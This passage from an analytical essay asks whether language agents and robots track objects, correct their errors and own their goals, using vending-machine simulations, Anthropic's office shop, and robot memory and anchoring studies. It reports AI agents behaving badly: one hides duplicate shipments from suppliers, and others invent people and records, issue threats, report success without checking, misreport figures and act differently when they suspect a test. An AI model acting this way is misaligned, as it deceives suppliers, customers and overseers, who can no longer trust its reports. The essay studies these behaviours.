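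In its shortest run, Sonnet instead searched for a support team that did not exist. It had also misread the rules, thinking it would fail after ten days without sales, when the run would end only after ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that the business was closed and from then on treated this as a fact, though the business was still open. When the $2 fees continued, it reported them to the FBI as theft. It added up the charges correctly, listing $24 (twelve fees) as stolen and $476 as remaining, but was wrong about what they were.

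Claude 3.5 Haiku checked storage once, before its goods arrived, and accused the wholesaler of keeping its money. It then sent a demand every day. One of the later demands gave the wholesaler one second to pay $30,926.50, long after the goods had arrived. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its starting money.

Some runs recovered, but Backlund and Petersson describe such recoveries as rare. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email and noticed from the date that the wholesaler had sent it after the agent's failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent had the evidence all along, but corrected its record only when it compared the two times. It then tried again and made some sales.

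A shortage of memory does not explain these failures well. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, 51 days after its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Sonnet also wrote a long summary of each day in the notes its scaffold provided, but it never read one back, so the summaries could not guide its later decisions.

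### The same business in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder to keep track of. The simulation lasts a year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, substitute other goods, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Grok 4.7 made $10,537, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reached $9,235.

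In the 2025 test, each model stopped selling, on average, before its run ended. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign of their performance declining. An agent that lost track of its stock would struggle to sell steadily for a year, so these agents probably keep a fairly accurate record of it.

The balance is a poor measure of this ability. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result, but poor record-keeping may not explain the gap, because an agent with perfect records can still pay too much for its drinks. *AutoVend* (2026), another test of agents that run vending machines, points out that final totals reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The simulation also helps the agents keep records by automatically adding each delivery to the storage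 list.

The agents' dishonesty is more informative. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent can follow such a policy only if it notices that it has received more than it ordered and paid for, which requires comparing its deliveries with its orders. Grok was detecting the mismatch and correcting its own representation of the stock without correcting the supplier's mistake.

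### The shop in Anthropic's office

A simulation can only go wrong in the ways its designers allow. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend*, which Anthropic published that June, describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

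Claudius monitored its stock and reordered when items ran low. It did worse with costs and payments. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost and sold some at a loss. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Its corrections also didn't last. After an employee questioned the point of a 25% employee discount when nearly all customers were employees, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

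The strangest errors concerned Claudius itself. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

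Claudius recovered after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting in which security staff explained that somebody had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place. Claudius stopped claiming to be human, but it did so by adding a second false record to the first. Someone watching only its behaviour would have thought the problem was fixed. Anthropic could not establish what set off the episode or how Claudius came out of it.

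For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and also opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The stock list now showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and another tool kept track of customers and orders. One of the most effective changes was the developers' rule that Claudius must use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

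Giving Claudius a manager helped much less. The manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, set targets and reviewed financial decisions. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the correct figure was $12,350.80. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" and an "infinite pipeline" of business across four continents. Anthropic notes that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so the manager's approval was a poor independent check.

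People therefore still had to correct many of the mistakes. A staff member persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the new manager. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic concluded that the agents needed "a great deal of human support", partly to stock shelves and partly to get them out of trouble with customers. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop with two agents and $1,000. According to Futurism, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

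### Longer tasks and better memory

Newer models have replaced the ones that made the worst of these errors, and they can work on much longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR gives only a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it says the figures it published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June are not robust. The hours also measure the person's working time, so the agent need not have kept track of anything for 16 hours.

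Software suits language agents well because a coding agent can use its tools to reread the files it edits and see exactly what they contain. Tests give it an independent check, since a test can fail when the agent expected it to pass. An agent in a shop has no equally easy and reliable way to check what is on a shelf.

Testing helps only if the agent also tests its last change. Upreti and colleagues give an illustrative example of a coding agent that corrects a faulty comparison in a program, runs the tests and sees a different failure. Its next edit accidentally restores the original fault, and the agent reports success without running the tests again. The agent lost track of its own earlier edit and, separately, reported a result it had not observed.

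Coding agents still leave many tasks unfinished. In the 11 November 2026 table of Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solves 40% of 30 programming tasks, although its attempts are 81% complete on average. These figures do not measure how often the agent detected that its solution was incomplete, which is what matters for self-correction.

ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly whether an agent can work out and follow the state of an unfamiliar environment. It consists of interactive puzzles with minimal instructions, so the agent has to explore, infer what counts as winning and reuse what it learned on earlier levels. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with another scaffold that uses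 OpenAI's own features for managing the context. We therefore can't say whether Astra can keep track of such an environment without specifying the scaffold.

Results on long conversations are less encouraging. In TRIP-Bench, which Upreti and colleagues cite, a task can involve 15 turns with a user and more than 150 tool calls. Agents succeeded at no more than half of the easier tasks and fewer than a tenth of the hardest. Other tests found that models can accept much more text than they can use well. Newer models may do better on both kinds of test. MIRROR, a study of sixteen models, found that they may have signals about their own reliability and still fail to use them when choosing what to do.

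### Mistaking the kind of environment

An agent can get every figure right and still be wrong about the kind of situation they describe. Claudius was wrong about whether it had a body, but its developers had also misinformed it. They told it that it was using email when its messages went through Slack, an office chat service, and they concealed that Andon Labs was acting as its wholesaler. Careful checking might have exposed both falsehoods, which would have given Claudius good reason to distrust other things it had been told.

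Newer models often suspect that they are in a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays a report from Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2 in Vending-Bench 2. The model knew that it was being tested and recalled the original paper, including that each product had a price elasticity and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and a customer's complaint was a test question, and it doubted that its trading partners were real. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale discounts by placing small orders, and it finished twelfth.

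Fable was right about the test and about the designers having planned for suppliers to fail. But a simulated bankruptcy still cuts off the supply of simulated drinks. Within the simulation, the agent's balance depended on the supplier, just as a game-playing program's score depends on the ball, whether or not a real company sent the emails. The account does not establish that suspicion caused the timid orders.

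Anthropic's audits found something similar in a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs that Mythos was treating the situation as a test to a specific choice Mythos made. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

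The same suspicion would be dangerous in an agent connected to real systems, and further checking may not remove it, because a good simulation returns the same readings as the real system. Anthropic's written guidance for Claude allows it to say that it suspects a test but calls it prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. For example, suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a test, and that deleting a customer's records would cost nothing in a test but £10,000 in reality. The expected cost of deleting them is still £500, far more than the cost of asking first. The agent can see that it should ask without settling what its words refer to.

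### How much of the requirement do they meet?

The best language agents now meet the weakest requirement, tracking, for long periods. They appear to keep accurate track of stock and money through a simulated year without human intervention, though the simulation maintains the storage list for them. Earlier models met the requirement only in some of their runs. The agent running the shop in Anthropic's office met it too, but people and purpose-built tools made many of the corrections.

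Language agents partly meet the second requirement, self-correction. They can find and repair an error when a tool result plainly contradicts a note, and coding agents have many such results. They are less reliable when they misinterpret the results. When Sonnet reported a crime, its ledger matched the bank balance to the dollar, so checking the balance again would not have helped. People had to tell Claudius that Sarah did not exist, and it did not accept the correction at once.

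Asking for help can be a form of self-correction. In the first Vending-Bench, Sonnet often asked its helper what the helper had done, whereas other models generally gave an instruction and moved on. A pilot who asks the controller for a new altimeter setting manages her own correction in much the same way. When developers force an agent to check every price, the agent carries out the check, but it was the developers who recognised the need for it.

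There is little sign that these agents meet the strongest requirement, ownership. Gemini 2.0 Flash begged for something to do and wrote of "existential dread", but a model trained on human writing can produce such sentences whether or not anything matters to it. Its goal of running the business came from its instructions, and failing would not have deprived it of anything it needed. The other part of ownership is revising one's own categories, and the agents have done slightly more of that. Claudius renamed part of its trade "specialty metal items" and set up a service for advance orders, but customers' requests and suggestions prompted both changes.

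## Do robots meet the criteria better than language models?

Robots look like a stronger case than language models because they can sense and handle particular objects. The agent that ran Anthropic's shop relied on people to handle everything in its refrigerator, but a robot with a camera and an arm can pick up a particular can from a shelf and carry it away. Light from the can reaches the robot's camera, and the robot's fingers close around the can. If the robot has misjudged the can's position, its fingers miss it.

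A robot's connection to a can through its camera and arm does not settle what its internal state refers to. The state that guides the arm could be about this can, about whatever stands at this spot, or about a red patch in the camera image. A state about any of these would guide the arm equally well until somebody moved the can. To refer to one particular can, the robot's state has to keep tracking that can when it is hidden, when it moves, and when a similar can stands beside it.

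### Anchoring a symbol to an object

Many robots have one program that plans and another that processes sensor readings. The planner uses symbols such as "b1", while the sensing program works with regions of an image. In *An introduction to the anchoring problem*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2003) define anchoring as linking a symbol to the sensor data that come from one physical object, and keeping that link over time. Their earlier paper, *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data* (2000), divides anchoring into finding, tracking and reacquiring an object.

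In *Have another look*, Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues explain these functions with the example of a robot that searches a burnt building for dangerous gas bottles. Suppose the planner issues a command to approach b1, described as a tall green gas bottle. The robot has to find an image region that fits the description. It then creates an anchor, a record that links b1 to that region and stores properties such as the bottle's colour and position. Tracking updates the position as the robot drives. If something hides the bottle, the robot has to reacquire it when it comes back into view.

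Reacquiring is the hardest of the three because the robot must find the same bottle as before, not just another green one. What it should do depends on how many candidates it sees and how fully each matches the description.

| What the robot sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| No bottle that matches | Searches from other places |
| Bottles that match as far as it can tell | Looks at them from other sides |
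| One full match | Accepts it |
| One full match and some partial ones | Accepts the full match, or checks the others first |
| Several full matches | Takes any of them if any will do, but cannot identify "the one I saw before" by looking |

Broxvall and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot. In one test it anchored b1 to a bottle with a mark on it, left the room and came back. By then it could not estimate its own position well enough to tell the marked bottle from an unmarked one by location, and the mark faced away. The robot drove round both bottles until it found the mark. This also worked when the experimenters moved the bottles while it was away.

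In another test, the two bottles were identical. The robot drove to a fixed point to correct its position, then used the bottles' locations to pick out the right one. If somebody had swapped the bottles while the robot was out of the room, the same procedure would have led it to the wrong one.

Anchoring is a clear case of reference maintenance, but it does not explain where reference comes from. The definition presupposes that the symbol and the sensor data already refer to objects, and requires only that they refer to the same one. In these tests, people supplied both the description of b1 and the patterns the camera program looked for.

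A strict division between planning and sensing also makes errors harder to find. *Correcting Anchoring Errors* (Mininger, 2019) points out that a planner cut off from the anchoring process lacks the information to detect that a known object has received a new label. The planner often has knowledge that would be useful to the anchoring process, such as that cutting an apple should turn one object into two.

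### A cup that somebody swapped

Distance alone is a poor guide to identity, as an illustration with invented figures shows. A robot expects a cup 1.00 metre along a table, with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres. It looks and sees a cup at 1.25 metres, and its sensor's standard deviation is 0.05 metres. If the errors are independent, the gap should have a standard deviation of

√(0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.112 metres

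The actual gap of 0.25 metres is about 2.2 times that. This is below the robot's limit of 3, so the robot matches the cup to the one it had already recorded.

It then combines the two figures as the battery meter does. It gives the new sighting a weight of 0.8, which moves the estimate to 1.20 metres and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.045 metres. If somebody has swapped the cup, the robot is now tracking a different cup, even though the smaller standard deviation implies more certainty about where its cup is.

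With a limit of 2, the robot would have detected this swap. But it would also reject the original cup about one time in twenty, and it would accept a different cup placed exactly where it expected the original.

The robot goes wrong because it checks only whether the sighting fits the old cup, not whether a new cup would fit it better. If a replacement is equally likely to be anywhere along a 2-metre table, the chance of seeing it in any given centimetre-wide strip is 0.5%. The chance of seeing the original in the strip at 1.25 metres is about 0.3%, so a sighting there is about 1.7 times as likely if the cup was swapped. If the robot initially puts the probability of a swap at 1%, the sighting raises it to only 1.7%. If the robot has seen someone clearing the table and starts at 50%, the sighting raises it to 63%, and a closer look is worthwhile.

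A closer look helps only if the cups differ in a feature the robot recorded before the swap, such as weight or a chip in the rim. If the new cup is an exact copy, as with the swapped USB stick, the robot could detect the swap only if it had watched the cup the whole time or heard about the swap from someone who had.

### Recognising a place

A robot that is wrong about its own position also misplaces everything it adds to its map. Suppose the delivery robot leaves its charging station, drives 100 metres round a ring of corridors and sees the station again, but its count of wheel turns puts it 2 metres too far east. By recognising the station, the robot learns that its position estimate drifted by 2 metres along the way.

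The mapping program can now correct the whole route. If the error built up evenly, the program moves the position it recorded after 50 metres by 1 metre, and the position after 75 metres by 1.5 metres. It also moves the walls and shelves on the map that the robot recorded from those positions. Engineers call this loop closure. The battery meter's correction changes only the current estimate, while loop closure also changes the robot's record of where it has been.

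A false recognition spreads errors in the same way. Suppose the wheel counts are accurate this time, and the corridor has two identical storeroom doors 4 metres apart. The robot passes the first door at the start, reaches the second at the end, and mistakes it for the first. The program calculates a 4-metre error that does not exist and, to correct it, moves the halfway point 2 metres out of place. If drift over such a loop has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the false error is only two standard deviations, so the limit that accepted the wrong cup would accept this match too. Afterwards the robot may fail to recognise places it knows, because its map now puts them in the wrong positions.

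To guard against false recognitions, a robot usually treats each recognition as provisional until others agree with it. A single false recognition tends to conflict with the correct ones, which agree with one another. This method works less well in a hotel where every floor has the same layout, because false recognitions can also agree with one another.

### Fixed skills or a single network

Millière and Buckner compare the two main designs that engineers first used to connect language models to robots. In SayCan, a separate language model helps choose from a list of skills the robot has already learned. The language model estimates how relevant each skill is to the instruction, another component estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation, and the system multiplies the two estimates. Suppose someone asks for help with a spill. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6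 for relevance but only 0.1 for success, because no sponge is in reach, while "go to the sink" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the sink.

In the other design, engineers train one network to turn images and instructions directly into movements. RT-2 represents movements as special pieces of text, so the network that answers questions about pictures can also move a robot arm.

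Millière and Buckner think a single network like RT-2 has a better claim than SayCan to have solved the vector grounding problem, the question of how a network's lists of numbers come to be about things. SayCan's language model learned only from text, and nothing in its training depended on what happened to a sponge. Networks like RT-2 "might deserve a different treatment" because their training includes the robot's own images and movements. Millière and Buckner are right to be cautious, because a network that learns by copying recorded movements does well when it matches the recording, just as the can-counting network did well by matching the clerk. One part of SayCan also has a good claim, since its estimate of success is right or wrong depending on what is in front of the robot.

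Newer systems do not fit either design. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, had GPT-6 Astra write out every position for a simulated arm and every command for its gripper, without giving it a list of skills or training it on the tasks. If the model's states are about the cups on the simulated table, that must be because of its general training or what it sees during the task.

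### Objects out of view

Jedlicki and colleagues used RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which the robot must remember something it can no longer see. In some, containers cover coloured cubes and the robot must pick up the one hiding a particular cube. In harder versions, the containers change places before the robot chooses. A network called π0.5, which saw only the current image, succeeded in 17% of these hidden-object tasks.

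In *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, Chen, Fang and Liu (2026) used GPT-6 Astra as a planner for π0.5. Astra uses stored images and a written record of progress to choose each step, π0.5 carries it out, and a small monitoring network judges when the step is finished. The table gives success rates, each averaged over two tasks.

| System | Containers stay in place | Containers change places |
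|---|---|---|
| PonderPounce-9B, trained on RoboMME | 96% | 30% |
| Astra as planner (Chen and colleagues) | 96% | 92% |
| Astra controlling the arm (Jedlicki and colleagues) | 97% | 97% |
| People choosing from ready-made skills | 91% | 91% |

PonderPounce's drop from 96% to 30% suggests that it often remembered where a cube had been without following the container that held it. A system that follows the container comes much closer to referring to one particular cube. Across all 16 tasks, Astra succeeded in 92.1% of attempts when it controlled the arm and 79.1% when it served as a planner.

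Both scores come from a simulator that pauses while Astra works. In Jedlicki and colleagues' test, each call took 18 seconds on average, and on a real table somebody could swap two cups in that time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test scenes that change while Astra is reasoning. Jedlicki and colleagues' score also comes from a single run, and they had done some of their development on the test tasks.

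Results on physical robots are lower but still encouraging. *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports an average success rate of 78.0% in five real-robot settings where the right action may depend on a count, an earlier position or a hidden object. A version without memory failed badly when the robot could not see how far the task had progressed. The form of memory also matters. In *MEM* (2026), a system that averaged its past images into a compressed summary had trouble remembering where several coffee mugs had been.

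### Recovering from mistakes

Until recently, most robots controlled by trained networks had no way to detect a failure, and a failure usually ended the attempt, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025). *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four networks recovered without help when they had the chance. π0.5 recovered 30.8% of the time, Wall-X 20.5%, ACT 6.5% and SmolVLA 3.2%.

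Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, examined individual actions by GPT-6 Astra in 12 sets of robot tasks. Before each action, Astra output a description of the action's goal. The researchers counted a failure as recovered if a later action corrected it, such as picking up a dropped object. Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failures within ten actions and from 57.7% by the end of the attempt. Nearly half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. These figures are not directly comparable with π0.5's because the tasks and the definitions of recovery differ.

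GPT-6 Astra also judged whether these actions succeeded. Its verdicts matched people's first judgements on 79% of 400 actions. Agreement rose above 90% after the people reviewed the disputed cases and accepted many of Astra's verdicts, but reviewing only disputed cases could not have lowered the figure.

Astra recovered from most failed grasps, but from only about a third of failures when aligning two parts precisely. In 9.5% of grasp failures, it continued the lifting or carrying motion although the object was no longer in the gripper. The camera could have revealed the loss, but the model missed it, much as some language agents overlook a tool result that contradicts their notes.

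Astra acted on a different object from the one it had named in only 0.2% of failures. This is good evidence that its movements follow its stated intentions, but weaker evidence that those intentions concern the right object. If Astra mistook a swapped cup for the original, said it would pick up that cup and did so, its action would still match its words.

Some errors are about what counts as success rather than the state of the world. In 25 of the 63 failures that Jedlicki and colleagues analysed, Astra declared the task finished too early. In 23 of these, it had been pushing a cube and stopped with its gripper closed, but the simulator required it to be open, so watching the cube more carefully would not have helped.

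An error in a robot's records can also outlast the action that caused it. If Chen and colleagues' monitor wrongly reports that a step is complete, the planner adds the step to its record and relies on that record from then on. In one task, Astra checks the monitor's report against the stored images and can reject it, so the system has two sources of information that can conflict.

People still supply some of the corrections. *FailSafe* (2025) notes that two earlier recovery methods needed an outside observer to step in. *Recova* (2026) describes robots that use recoveries they have learned, and turn to human demonstrations when none is suitable. The demonstration solves the immediate problem and adds to what the robots can do alone, so they should depend on people less as they gain experience.

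### Tracking, self-correction and ownership in robots

Robots meet the tracking requirement better than language models do for particular objects. A robot gets a new signal with each sensor reading, and the best systems can now follow hidden objects through several moves, at least in simulation. This advantage is limited to what the robot's sensors can detect, so a delivery robot may have a box's exact location but no information about who ordered it.

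Robots are also better equipped to correct themselves, because a failed grasp produces evidence that does not depend on the robot's earlier beliefs. How well they use this evidence varies, from SmolVLA's 3% to Astra's 58%. The best results come from a language model that controls or directs an arm, so better interpretation of sensor data, rather than better sensors, accounts for much of the improvement. Errors of identity remain harder to correct than errors of position, because an arm gets immediate evidence when it misses a cup but may get none when it picks up the wrong one.

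Having a body brings robots only slightly closer to ownership. A robot's errors can affect the robot itself, since it can break its own arm, or lose track of its charging station and eventually stop working. But it does not continually rebuild itself as a bacterium does. People build it, repair it and decide what it is for.

Robots have shown little sign of revising their own categories either. When several bottles fully match a description, the robot needs a more precise one, and Broxvall and colleagues left open how it could get it. A language model might suggest "the one with the dented cap". But in Chen and colleagues' system, the planner must phrase every instruction using templates people wrote for the task. Millière and Buckner argue that agents built on language models are not fully autonomous, because their behaviour ultimately rests on a prompt that a person wrote. Giving such an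 agent an arm does not change where its goals come from.
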